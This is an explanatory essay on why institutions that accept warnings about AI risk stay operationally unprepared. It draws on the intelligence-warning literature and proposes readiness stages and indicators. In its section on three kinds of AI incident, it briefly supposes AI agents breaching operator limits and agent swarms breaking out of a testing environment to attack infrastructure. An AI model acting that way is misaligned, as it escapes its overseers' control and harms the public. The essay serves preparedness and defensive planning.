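# Closing the gap between an accepted AI risk warning and operational preparedness

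## What it means to accept a warning and still be unprepared

A warning is a judgement that a specific harm may come, given to someone who could act on it. Governments receive warnings about wars, epidemics and terrorist attacks, and companies receive them about fires, fraud and, more recently, the AI systems some of them build. The recipients often agree. Officials repeat the warning in speeches and write it into strategy papers, but when the event comes, nobody has the legal power, the spare staff or even the right telephone numbers to deal with it. Researchers on conflict prevention use the term "warning-response gap" for the distance between receiving or accepting a warning and taking action that fits it.

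Operational preparedness means having the people, authority, money, tools and practised procedures to act when the event happens. Accepting a warning provides none of these. A finance ministry that expects a bank run will be as helpless during one as a ministry that dismisses the idea, if neither has arranged emergency lending.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now among those who accept the warning, and their staff repeat it publicly. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd to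 anyone who has taken in the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Warning and acceptance

Warning professionals disagree about what a warning is. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) reviewed the US literature and found contradictory definitions. An old directive for the intelligence agencies defined warning as everything they do to keep the president and the armed forces from being surprised. The Defense Department's handbook defines it as a distinct communication to a decision-maker about a threat. The handbook's definition is more useful for judging readiness because a communication has a recipient and a date, so an observer can ask what the recipient did afterward.

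Cynthia Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the Department of Defense, wrote in her 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* that warning takes more than sending a message. The decision-maker must also recognise the message as a warning and trust its senders enough to act. Henry Kissinger, a former US national security adviser, reputedly expressed the recipient's view: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me."

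A warning is accepted when its recipient agrees, in words or in official documents, that the danger is real. The recipient doesn't have to think the event is certain, and the warning can still be wrong. American leaders, for example, accepted intelligence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and went to war over them, but the weapons did not exist.

Accepting a warning does not always oblige the recipient to build a defence. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School argue, in KCSI's *Born to warn*, that a conscious and informed decision to take no countermeasures also counts as a response. This seems right, but it gives an easy excuse to a government that never considered the question. From outside, its inaction looks much like a deliberate decision not to act, unless governments that make such decisions record them and their reasons.

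### Five stages of readiness

There are several stages between agreeing with a warning and being ready for the event, and an observer can check each one separately. For example, a developer might accept a warning that thieves could copy one of its models and still be unprepared for the theft.

1. Someone in authority has acknowledged the danger. The evidence is a speech, a strategy paper or a published policy that describes the theft as a real possibility.
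2. Staff have written a plan. It sets out who does what in the first hour and the first week, in enough detail for a new employee to follow.
3. The plan has an owner and a budget, meaning a named person who answers for the work and a line in this year's accounts.
4. The capability exists. The engineer on duty at three in the morning can see a large outbound copy under way, and has both the access and the permission to cut the connection.
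5. The people who would respond have tested the capability against a clock and repaired what failed. The evidence is a dated record of the exercise, with the fixes it led to.

This is a checklist, not a validated scale, and institutions do not always complete its stages in order. On 11 September 2001 the US authorities closed the country's commercial airspace with no plan for doing so on that scale. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) describes the closure as an intelligent improvisation. It could work because the controllers, radios and chain of command were already there for other purposes. An institution can therefore sometimes respond well without a plan, but it cannot do so without the capability. The first two stages produce documents that outsiders can read. Evidence for the other three is in budgets, duty rosters and system logs, which an assessor usually has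 to ask for.

### Strategic and tactical warning

How much a recipient can do depends on the kind of warning. Tactical warning concerns a specific, imminent threat. In Grabo's military version, the attack is under way, or so close that the forces are moving and nobody can recall them, which leaves almost no time to redeploy a defence. Strategic warning is more general and comes early enough for decision-makers to take countermeasures or even prevent the threat. The intelligence scholars John Gentry and Joseph Gordon put its horizon at six months to two years.

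Proctor would like to retire both terms because he thinks confusion over their meaning does practical harm. Some writers separate them by time, others by how specific the threat is, and others by whether the message goes to a president or a field commander. His objection is fair, but the terms still mark a difference that matters for preparation if they are separated only by time and specificity.

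The political scientist Erik Dahl holds that detailed tactical warning, rather than strategic warning, prevents attacks, whatever decision-makers may say about wanting the long view. Proctor (2025), reviewing *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a collection of 16 recent cases edited by Grønning and Stenslie, judged that the cases generally support Dahl. He may well be right, but his argument leaves out that tactical warning can only trigger measures that someone prepared earlier, on vaguer evidence. In one of the cases, Norwegian lawmakers heard a general warning that Russia wanted to acquire sensitive technology by buying companies, and they gave the government broad powers to intervene in activities that threatened national security. Less than three years later, in March 2021, the government used those powers to stop a Russian purchase of the engine maker Bergen Engines. The specific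 warning about that sale was useful because the law was already in place.

### Two ways for warning to fail

Grønning and Stenslie treat warning as a joint effort between intelligence services, which detect threats and warn of them, and decision-makers, who respond. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service fails to detect the threat or fails to communicate a warning. In a Type B failure, decision-makers receive the warning but do not act on it.

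A real case can involve both Type A, a failure to warn, and Type B, a warning that arrives and changes nothing. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's services had seen training assaults on replicas of Israeli military installations, and the head of military intelligence later admitted that they had failed to warn. But foreign partners had also told Israel to expect "something big" from Hamas, and that warning changed nothing. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is a clearer example of Type B. According to the editors, American leaders mistrusted their own intelligence services and ignored reports of a deadly virus spreading in and beyond China.

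The COVID-19 case is a Type B failure caused by disbelief, which calls for persuasion. A Type B failure can also occur after persuasion has worked, when the recipient publicly agrees with the warning but still has no working capability when the event comes. More evidence does little to help such a recipient. Accepted warnings about AI belong to this second kind of Type B failure.

A Type B failure can be mistaken for a success. In the months before February 2022, US and British intelligence services warned accurately and repeatedly that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. The Cipher Brief's *Why correct intelligence often fails* presents this as a correct warning followed by a policy response that did not match its urgency. In their KCSI article, Grønning and Stenslie do not class the episode as a warning failure, since decision-makers took the countermeasures they found available and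 appropriate. The first reading compares the response with the danger, while the second compares it with the options available that winter. The first is the better test of readiness, because a lack of options is itself a result of not preparing.

### From Pearl Harbor to the warning-response problem

The modern study of warning grew out of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Organised practice began during the Berlin blockade of the late 1940s, when American analysts started to list the activities a foreign power would probably carry out before going to war. After North Korea surprised Washington in June 1950, the agencies set up a joint Watch Committee, which met at least weekly and lasted 25 years.

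The founding book on this question is *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962), in which a RAND historian asked how a country with so many warnings could be so unprepared. American codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic and military moves. Wohlstetter concluded that the evidence was scattered across agencies. Signals pointing towards Siberia or the south obscured some of it, bureaucracy delayed some, and secrecy kept some from the people who needed it. Four decades later, the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 cited the book (Los Angeles Times, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*).

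Readers tend to remember Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor for its discussion of signals and noise, but the economist Thomas Schelling emphasized other problems in the foreword. "Rarely has a government been more expectant," he wrote. "We just expected wrong." He listed several ingredients of surprise that are not failures to see a threat: responsibility so loosely assigned that action gets lost, contingencies that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, and people who cannot rise to an occasion until they are sure it is the occasion. Grabo argued that the Navy and Army could have avoided the disaster had they fully used the reconnaissance they already had to search for the Japanese fleet. Wohlstetter herself moved toward this view in a later paper comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis. She called the problem of warning "inseparable from the problem of decision" and recommended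 preparing a finer range of responses, so that a government with ambiguous information could act without committing to a full response.

A generation later, the question moved from surprise attack to civil wars and humanitarian crises, which usually develop slowly and in plain view. George and Holl (1997) named the problem in a report for the Carnegie Corporation, *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, and looked for its causes largely in the position of the officials who receive the warnings. Forecasting has improved a good deal since, but the gap has not closed. Monnier, Benett and colleagues, in *Warning Without Response*, observe that even robust early-warning systems rarely set off timely political action. They add that many places where the data point to imminent conflict lack the capacity to respond quickly, a cause that is easy to overlook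 among the psychological and political ones.

### Build time and response time

Build time is how long it takes to create a capability that does not yet exist, such as by passing a law, hiring a team or installing monitoring. Response time is how long it takes to detect, verify, decide and act once an incident has begun. Strategic warning can come early enough to build a missing capability, but tactical warning leaves time only to respond.

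Simple arithmetic follows. Let *L* be the time from accepting the warning to the event, *d* the delay before work starts, and *B* the build time. The capability exists on the day only if

*d* + *B* ≤ *L*.

With *R* for response time and *H* for the time until the harm becomes irreversible, the capability then helps only if

*R* ≤ *H*.

Suppose an event is nine months away and the defence takes eight months to build. The institution has one month to spare. If it spends three months deciding who should pay, it can no longer finish the defence in time, though nothing will look wrong for another six months. A defence that is ready on time must also work quickly enough, because one that needs two days to operate can't stop a theft that takes an afternoon.

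The difficulty is that nobody knows *L*. The longer a capability takes to build, the earlier the work must start, and the weaker the evidence will be when someone has to commit money. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* builds this into a mathematical model of the analyst's choice, using Pearl Harbor as its example. In the model, whether to warn depends on the probabilities, the consequences of a false alarm and of a miss, and the lead time that an appropriate response would need. Waiting to be sure in effect means relying on capabilities that take almost no time to build.

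### Three kinds of AI incident

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model without the developer's monitoring or consent. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal under limited supervision by using software tools, for example to run code or send messages.

Three kinds of incident most directly test a developer's or a government's readiness. The first is the theft of model weights, against which RAND has graded defences into security levels. The time needed to build these defences matters most here, because the owner cannot recover a copy once it is stolen. The second is the control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. The operator must then be the first to respond to a problem that its own system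 caused. The third is an attack in which people use AI agents against others' systems. The victims, the model's developer and the government may each hold part of the evidence and part of the power to act.

Two of the three appear in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). The Axios article, published on 9 October 2026, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They expected a large one, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet connections or even power and water. The cause might be a swarm of agents breaking out of an internal testing environment, or a person misusing a model already on the market. As an example of misuse, Curi cited a campaign against South Korean financial firms, in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the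 data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The scenarios do not include the theft of model weights.

Many insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to 12 months. This is a strategic warning, with a rough date and form but no named attacker or target. It comes from people in the same industry as those who would have to act on it. Yet the planning Curi describes is mainly a race to educate members of Congress so that the companies can shape the laws that would follow a disaster, though it also includes red-teaming of worst cases (trying to break one's own defences or assumptions). Educating Congress prepares the companies for the political aftermath, but it would not stop an agent or restore a water supply.

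The report does not prove that operational work is missing. Curi's sources were talking about political planning, where a company's ability to shut down its own agents would not necessarily come up. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI said that it runs preparedness exercises in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and that these "are not treated as inevitable". A company can accept the warning without thinking the scenarios are inevitable, just as people hold fire drills without thinking a fire is. The exercises OpenAI describes would count as work at the fifth stage, but its statement leaves out what the teams rehearsed, whether the people with authority took part, and what the company fixed afterwards.

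The insiders' timeline makes those details urgent. Six to 12 months from the report is April to October 2027. A defence that takes ten months to build, begun the day Curi published, would be ready in August, four months into that window.

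## Why institutions that believe a warning do not prepare

George and Holl base their explanation of the warning-response gap on a conflict over timing. Specialists in preventive diplomacy, the effort to stop disputes turning violent, agree that prevention requires early warning. But the leaders who receive the warnings prefer to postpone hard choices, and acting on an early warning means making those choices before they have to.

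Better forecasting alone can't close the gap. If a forecast arrives six months sooner, engineers have more time to build, but the leader can also wait six months longer.

Most explanations of passivity concern warnings that don't reach the decision-maker or that the decision-maker doubts. *Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) collects the usual ones from decades of research on surprise: noise obscures the signal, superiors don't pass the report on, or the decision-maker is too busy, distrusts the warner or has political reasons to discard the message. George and Holl add that even without these obstacles, leaders may take a warning very seriously and still hold back from acting.

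### Believing and holding back

In early 1950 the US government had reports of a military build-up in North Korea, but it also had a settled policy on the South. American combat troops had left the year before, and in January the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had publicly described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that did not include Korea. George and Holl use the case to show how hard it can be for a government to take a warning seriously when doing so means reopening a decision it has already made.

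*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) cites a study by Borer, Twining and Burkett, which similarly found that US intelligence gave clear warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence officials largely failed to recognise the warnings because they were pursuing other policies, some of which the warnings contradicted. When North Korea invaded in June 1950, President Truman committed ground troops within a week, reversing a policy that officials had treated as settled that spring.

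Korea is an imperfect example of an accepted warning because some officials thought an attack unlikely. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those officials doubted the evidence on its merits or because believing it would have been awkward. The same difficulty will arise with AI developers, whose nearest equivalent to a settled policy is the release schedule. A security team that takes the theft of model weights seriously may conclude that the company should not train its next model until it can protect that model from theft. Executives can agree with everything the team says about the risk of theft and still decline to discuss the schedule.

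In Rwanda the obstacle was reluctance to intervene. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding the UN force there, cabled New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and a plan to kill members of the Tutsi minority. Dallaire wanted to seize the weapons. Headquarters forbade it, saying a raid would exceed the force's mandate. Eighteen American soldiers had died in Mogadishu the previous October, and neither Washington nor the UN wanted another intervention of that kind. Two weeks after the killing began in April, the Security Council voted to cut the force from about 2,500 to 270.

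Disbelief also played a part in Rwanda. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, notes that earlier ethnic massacres there had killed thousands of people. A forecaster who started from those figures and adjusted upward would probably still have predicted far fewer than the 800,000 deaths that occurred. So an official could sincerely accept a warning of violence and expect a much smaller event. When an institution claims to accept a warning, it is worth checking how serious an event it expects, because a company that expects an "AI incident" may be picturing only a week of bad press.

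People who accept a danger but fear the consequences of acting can keep asking for more evidence. Copple describes a US military planning session in which officers tried to define "unambiguous warning", the sign of war that would trigger their plan. They argued for more than 90 minutes and disagreed more at the end than at the start. The commanders at Pearl Harbor also had plenty of evidence that the base could be attacked. Navy war games had opened with a carrier raid on it, and in December 1940 the admiral in charge of naval forces in Hawaii had warned in a memo that Japan would probably strike there first, from the air. Admiral Kimmel and General Short could have acted on the formal war warning of 27 November 1941, but they waited for a clearer one.

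Copple wants planners to stop relying on unambiguous warning and to act instead on an adversary's posture and readiness. The advice is sound for measures that take a long time to build, but her evidence is one-sided. Her two main cases are disasters that followed ambiguous signs, and she does not count the times similar signs led to nothing.

Woocher offers a psychological reason for the waiting. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to risk a large loss later rather than accept a smaller, certain one now. Suppose a minister can spend $50 million on a defence or face a 10% chance of losing $1 billion. The gamble costs $100 million on average, twice the price of the defence, but it leaves a 90% chance of losing nothing. That chance is tempting even to a minister who fully believes the 10% estimate. Woocher also reviewed strategies for countering such biases and concluded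 that none had yet fully proved itself in real warning work.

### What voters pay for

Leaders answer to people who may reward the wrong kind of spending. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured this for US presidents. For the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they collected county-level data on votes, damage from natural disasters, and federal spending in the three years before each election. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. Their regressions compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for nationwide swings, so a county's usual loyalties or a strong economy should not distort the result.

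When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Federal spending followed the same pattern. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 it spent five cents, or one cent excluding firefighting grants that had more to do with terrorism than with floods.

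None of this would matter much if preparedness didn't work, so Healy and Malhotra tested that as well. They found that a 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles went with a 0.105% fall in disaster damage in the next. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so the damage avoided per extra dollar was

(0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion) ÷ (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37.

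That saving covers only one four-year cycle. Levees and plans keep working afterwards, though they wear out and later savings are worth less today. Assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, the estimated total value of the dollar spent is about $15.

The $15 figure has since become a slogan, but it is less certain than it looks. The standard error on the 0.105 is 0.042, so a 95% range for the one-cycle saving runs from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, presumably the most urgent ones, so the next project on the list would save less. Even the low end of the range is more than the dollar spent.

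Voters may overlook preparedness because of the form it takes. They rewarded relief that went straight to individuals but ignored relief for collective purposes such as clearing debris, and almost all preparedness is collective. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward it in that form. Two other explanations did not fit the data. Impatience did not explain the pattern, since spending in the election year had about the same effect as spending over the full three years. Nor were voters simply crediting the wrong president, since projects that began and ended within one term also won no votes.

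Some evidence hints that voters reward preparedness more when they can see it. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, improved their vote by 1.9 points more in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because they could not rule out other differences between the counties. They also mention airport security after September 2001, a highly visible precaution on which the government may have spent too much. But the interest a disaster creates fades quickly. Less than three years after Hurricane Katrina, only 2% of New Orleans voters ranked flood protection as the top concern in rebuilding.

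The preparations that someone judging an institution can see most easily may therefore be the ones it was most tempted to make. A developer gets credit for a safety policy as soon as it publishes one, but hardly anyone outside the company will notice whether the night shift can cut off a network connection.

### What a developer stands to lose

AI developers' incentives also favour too little preparation. If a developer's model helps a criminal shut down a water company, the town goes without water and the utility pays for the repairs. The developer may lose customers, face lawsuits and get months of bad publicity, but it will not bear the whole loss. Economists call the loss that falls on others an externality.

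The effect is easy to write down. Let *C* be the yearly cost of preparing, Δ the amount by which preparation lowers the yearly chance of an incident, and *H* the total harm an incident would do. Preparing is worthwhile for society if

Δ × *H* > *C*.

The developer bears only a share *s* of the harm. If preparing also delays its products, it loses a further amount *K* to competitors. It gains from preparing only if

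*s* × Δ × *H* > *C* + *K*.

A developer can fully believe a warning and still lose money by acting on it, because it would bear only part of the harm. In a hypothetical case, an incident would do $5 billion of harm, and spending $20 million a year on preparation would lower its annual chance by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $50 million a year to society. To a developer that would bear a fifth of the harm, it is worth $10 million a year, half of what the preparation costs.

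The share *s* depends on the incident. When a thief copies model weights, the owner loses valuable property and so has a strong reason to prevent the theft, but other people bear any harm the thief then does with the model. When attackers use a developer's agents against banks or hospitals, *s* is probably smaller. Courts can raise *s* by making developers pay for the damage, but only up to the value of the company's assets. Fear of a political backlash also raises it. The executives who are privately planning for public revolt evidently expect a catastrophe to cost their companies a great deal.

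*K* depends on what rivals do. A laboratory that delays a release by two months to finish its security work may permanently lose customers to rivals, but if every laboratory delayed by two months, most of those sales would just happen later. Each company might therefore welcome a general slowdown but refuse to slow down alone. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement asked the US government for help in building the means to slow down, as one would expect from people in this position.

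Competition is a good explanation for why a developer lacks safeguards that would delay a product, but it doesn't explain well why other safeguards are missing. Deciding who may shut down an agent at night doesn't delay a release, and rehearsing the shutdown takes an afternoon. If a developer lacks these quick measures as well as the slower ones, competition is not the only cause.

### What is missing once the recipient agrees

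Scholars disagree about whether failures of this kind can be cured. The political scientist Richard Betts was pessimistic. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that no reorganisation will prevent them, because evidence stays ambiguous, people judge it with mixed feelings, and reforms introduced after the last disaster fade. He blamed the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He thought the standard remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always planning for the worst case, either take more time than leaders have or cause new problems.

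Israel's experience supports his claim that reforms decay. Copple recounts that after Egypt's surprise attack in 1973, the Agranat Commission recommended making room for dissent among intelligence analysts. Yet when Israeli intelligence officers obtained Hamas's plan for the October 2023 attack more than a year in advance, they dismissed it as "totally imaginative".

Much of Betts's argument concerns leaders who dismiss a warning, and that part loses its force once they have accepted it. His argument about decay becomes stronger, because a capability built after an accepted warning may have to wait years for the event, with nothing in the meantime to justify its budget. Betts still saw value in preparing. In his later book, *Surprise Attack*, he accepted that some surprise is unavoidable and wanted forces larger than a defence strictly needs. An article in War on the Rocks applies the same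 idea to computer networks, concluding that surprise in cyberspace is inevitable but devastation is not. Estonia's defenders knew weeks ahead that Russian nationalists were plotting the cyberattacks of 2007, and the attacks still shocked them.

Erik Dahl is more hopeful and trusts precise tactical warning. His *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* compares failures with successes, which most of the literature neglects, and finds that the successes needed receptive decision-makers as well as precise warning. In his best pair of cases, Pearl Harbor and Midway, analysts had the information and presented it both times, but Admiral Nimitz believed them before Midway, in June 1942.

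Midway suggests that acting on a warning takes the means to respond, as well as the two things Dahl's account requires, precise intelligence and a willing listener. An accepted warning already has the listener, but it may lack the other two. Nimitz had all three. The dockyard at Pearl Harbor patched up the damaged carrier *Yorktown* in about three days, in time for the battle. With the same intelligence but no dockyard, he would have fought with two carriers instead of three.

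The pandemic is a harder test for Dahl's view. Dahl found in *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure* that years of general warnings about outbreaks had almost no effect and did not even lead governments to improve their medical intelligence. When COVID-19 arrived, the specific warning about it was poor. According to Just Security, President Trump's briefers told him on 23 January 2020 that "the good news was the virus did not appear that deadly." Dahl can fairly say that this supports his view, since there was no precise warning and the response failed. But a government that ignores general warnings may never build the medical intelligence that could produce a precise one.

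A third approach, set out in *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) and at book length in *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019), treats warning as persuasion. Persuasion still matters after the recipient accepts a warning, provided that the warner argues for a particular measure, at a stated price, to someone who can approve it. For example, a chief executive may accept that thieves want the company's model weights without being persuaded that the company should spend $20 million this year on stopping them. People who warn about AI have put most of their effort into convincing others that the threat exists.

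Ikani objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures. She scores each case on three scales: whether the analysis was accurate and timely, whether the message reached the right people, and how receptive those people were. Her cases are Britain and COVID-19, Russian interference in the 2016 US election, and the European Union before Russia annexed Crimea, which she reconstructed from 23 public records. Performance within a single case varied across the scales, and doing well on one could mean doing worse on another.

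The scales help to locate a fault, but the third works less well for accepted warnings because it combines how receptive decision-makers are with how they respond. A developer that publicly endorses a warning but makes no preparations would get the same middling score as one that partly believes the warning and partly prepares. An assessor should score belief and action separately.

Ikani's later study, *Heed the warning* (2026), found a different problem in how NATO handled the fall of Kabul in 2021, the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the coup in Niger in 2023. In all three cases, the decisive failure was that the alliance did not turn its members' differing views into a consensus it could act on. This was clearest before the invasion of Ukraine, which the United States predicted correctly while Germany and France, Copple notes, refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. It makes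 little sense to ask whether NATO believed the warning, since only some members did. The same applies to a company whose security staff are alarmed but whose finance department isn't.

### When doing nothing is reasonable

Some of this inaction comes from a lack of time rather than weakness, because officials receive far more warnings than they can study. Betts, who served briefly as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, recalled that even he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work; a president has less time and more subjects to cover.

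Most warnings also come to nothing. Betts repeats the story of a Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and heard predictions of war every year. "I denied it each time," he reputedly said. "I was only wrong twice." He was wrong about the two world wars, but he was still right more often than the people who predicted war. Woocher's review suggests that warning analysts tend to overestimate risk, partly because imagining a disaster in detail makes it seem more likely.

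Even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 situations will turn into real attacks. The system catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm in 5% of the 990 harmless cases, or about 50 times. That makes about 59 alarms, of which nine are real, so a leader who ignores them all will be right about five times out of six.

False alarms also make later warnings less persuasive. Israel's military command rated the chance of an Egyptian attack higher in May 1973 than it did in October. No attack came in May, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, had been wrong in front of colleagues. He later complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October, when he was right, he could not persuade them. A successful warning can also look mistaken, because an attacker who has lost the advantage of surprise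 may call off the attack.

Institutions that believe a warning may also fail to prepare because responses can do harm. The Iraq war began with an accepted warning that was wrong. Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, wrote early in the pandemic that even the best-informed policymakers sometimes face "excruciating trade-offs" that no amount of warning removes (*Former CIA Officer*, 2020). A developer that cuts off access to its model whenever it suspects misuse may disconnect a hospital that depends on the model.

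This is a strong argument against going to war, calling up the reserves or halting a product on thin evidence, but a much weaker one for having no plan. If the odds that the alarm is right are one in six, the leader in the example would do well to pay for any measure that costs less than about 15% of the loss it would prevent, and many preparations cost far less than that. They are also mostly harmless. Practising a shutdown provokes nobody, and if the attack never comes, the company has lost only an afternoon. Scarce attention is also a reason to make these decisions in advance, on a quiet day when fewer other matters compete for it.

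### Finding the cause

Several of these causes may affect the same institution, and they call for different remedies. More evidence might help a board that underestimates how large an incident could be, but it will not help one that expects others to bear the damage. The table lists signs to look for in documents, budgets and interviews. Each sign is a reason to ask further questions but is not proof.

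| Cause | Sign by which an observer recognises it |
|---|---|
| Acting would reopen a settled policy | Speeches mention the danger, but release dates, budgets and strategy are the same as before the warning. Staff who point out the conflict hear that the policy is not up for discussion. |
| Leaders accept a smaller danger than the warner described | Asked to describe the event, they describe something the institution has already survived. |
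| Leaders are waiting for certainty | Nobody can say what evidence would be enough, or the plan starts from a sign that would appear only after the harm had begun. |
| A certain cost now looks worse than a possible loss later | The request for money moves to next year, every year, although nobody claims that the danger has shrunk. |
| Outsiders reward relief and visible gestures | Money arrives after incidents and drains away in quiet years. Published policies are in good order, while unseen capabilities have no budget. |
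| Most of the harm would fall on others | The risk assessment counts lawsuits and lost sales but leaves out damage to the public. |
| Competitors make delay expensive | Cheap measures are in place, but those that would hold up a product are missing. Executives say they would act if their rivals did. |
| Nobody has time | The warning has no regular place on the agenda, and the last discussion among people with authority was many months ago. |
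| False alarms have worn out the warner | After an alarm that came to nothing, managers raised the threshold for reporting or stopped inviting the person who had sounded it. |
| Members of the institution disagree | A joint statement exists, but departments or allies interviewed separately give different answers about how likely the event is and who would act. |
| Leaders considered the matter and chose not to act | A dated record gives the reasons, the options they rejected and a date for looking again. |

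## Turning a general warning into indicators someone can watch

A board can accept a warning that someone may steal the company's model, but the engineer on duty needs something specific to watch, such as a log of who has opened the files. Intelligence services turn general warnings into specific signs to watch for with a method called indications and warning, which grew out of lists that American analysts began drawing up during the Berlin blockade.

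An indicator is an observable sign that is more likely if the threat is developing than if it is not. Analysts list indicators in advance, and when one appears, they call it an indication. Grabo thought "indication" was a good word for this because it is only a symptom of what may be coming.

### From a feared event to a watch list

The first step is to describe the feared event precisely enough that two people would later agree on whether it had happened. "A serious AI security incident" is too vague, but "someone outside the company obtains a complete copy of the weights of our most capable model" is precise enough.

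Next, analysts build a pathway of the steps that must happen before the event, as Batchelder advises in *Combating Surprise*, a guide for intelligence analysts. To steal model weights, an outsider has to get into the company's network, find the files, gain permission to read them, copy them and send the copy out. An employee who already has access can skip most of these steps, so insider theft needs a separate pathway.

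The best indicators come from steps that the adversary can't skip. An army preparing to attack usually has to alert its units, move them forward and bring up supplies. But Grabo points out that an attacker needs to take very few political steps, and before Pearl Harbor Japan avoided any that might have given the attack away. Similarly, a thief has to send the files out but doesn't have to boast about it on a hackers' forum. Even a necessary step can be hard to recognise. Armies have long passed off deployments as exercises, and a thief can time a copy to look like the nightly backup.

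For each step, the analysts then list signs that would show up in data the company collects. If the storage system doesn't record who reads a file, "unusual reads of the weight files" can't serve as an indicator until the company pays for that logging.

For each sign, the list should also give the name of its watcher, the screen or log to check, how often to check it, whom to call, and who takes over during holidays.

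Finally, the organisation sets watch levels, which determine how closely people watch. At the normal level, an engineer might review the list once a week. At a raised level, the review becomes daily and the organisation keeps its logs for longer. At the highest level, two people watch around the clock. The organisation decides separately what to do besides watching.

Watch levels need a rule for lowering them as well as for raising them. Early in the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on western Europe, often at the last minute. The warnings of those attacks were valid when sent but looked false afterwards, and when he attacked on 10 May 1940, the French and Dutch had stopped believing them and did not alert their forces. Grabo adds that a lull in new signs just before an attack is not unusual. A quiet week is therefore a poor reason to lower the level, and finding and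 dealing with the cause of the signs is a better one.

A watch list covers only part of the work of warning. In place of strategic and tactical warning, the terms he wants to retire, Proctor proposes four functions:

- **Exploratory warning:** analysts survey the whole range of threats, to inform strategy and budgets.
- **Transition warning:** analysts track particular threats closely, so that leaders know when to carry out a plan or take preventive action.
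- **Dynamic warning:** analysts support quick decisions about where to put people and resources during a crisis.
- **Explicit warning:** someone delivers the message, persuasively, to those with the authority and responsibility to act.

The indicator list belongs mainly to transition warning. A company that has only this list will miss any threat nobody thought to include, and an engineer who sees a clear sign at night may not know whom to call.

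### What an alert is worth

An indicator is useful if it appears much more often when the threat is real than when it is not. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that theft attempts occur in 1 week in 1,000, and that an alert fires in 80% of those weeks and in 2% of the others.

Out of 100,000 weeks, 100 contain a theft attempt, and the alert fires in 80 of them. It also fires in 2% of the 99,900 ordinary weeks, which makes 1,998 false alarms. The probability that an alert is real is therefore

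80 ÷ (80 + 1,998) ≈ 4%.

Now suppose a second alert has the same rates and is independent of the first. Both fire in 64 of the 100 weeks with a theft attempt (80% of 80) and in about 40 of the ordinary weeks (2% of 1,998). If both fire in the same week, the probability of a theft attempt is

64 ÷ (64 + 40) ≈ 62%.

This is Bayes' theorem, which Grabo recommended because it makes analysts weigh every piece of evidence separately, including evidence they would rather ignore. In odds form, the odds after an alert equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here is 80% ÷ 2% = 40. If the alert fired in 40% of ordinary weeks instead of 2%, the ratio would be only 2, and an alert would raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%.

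Reducing false alarms usually improves the ratio more than catching the last few thefts. An alert that fired in every week with a theft attempt, but still fired in 2% of ordinary weeks, would raise the probability of an attempt to 4.8%. An alert that still caught only 80% of attempts, but fired in just 1% of ordinary weeks, would raise it to 7.4%.

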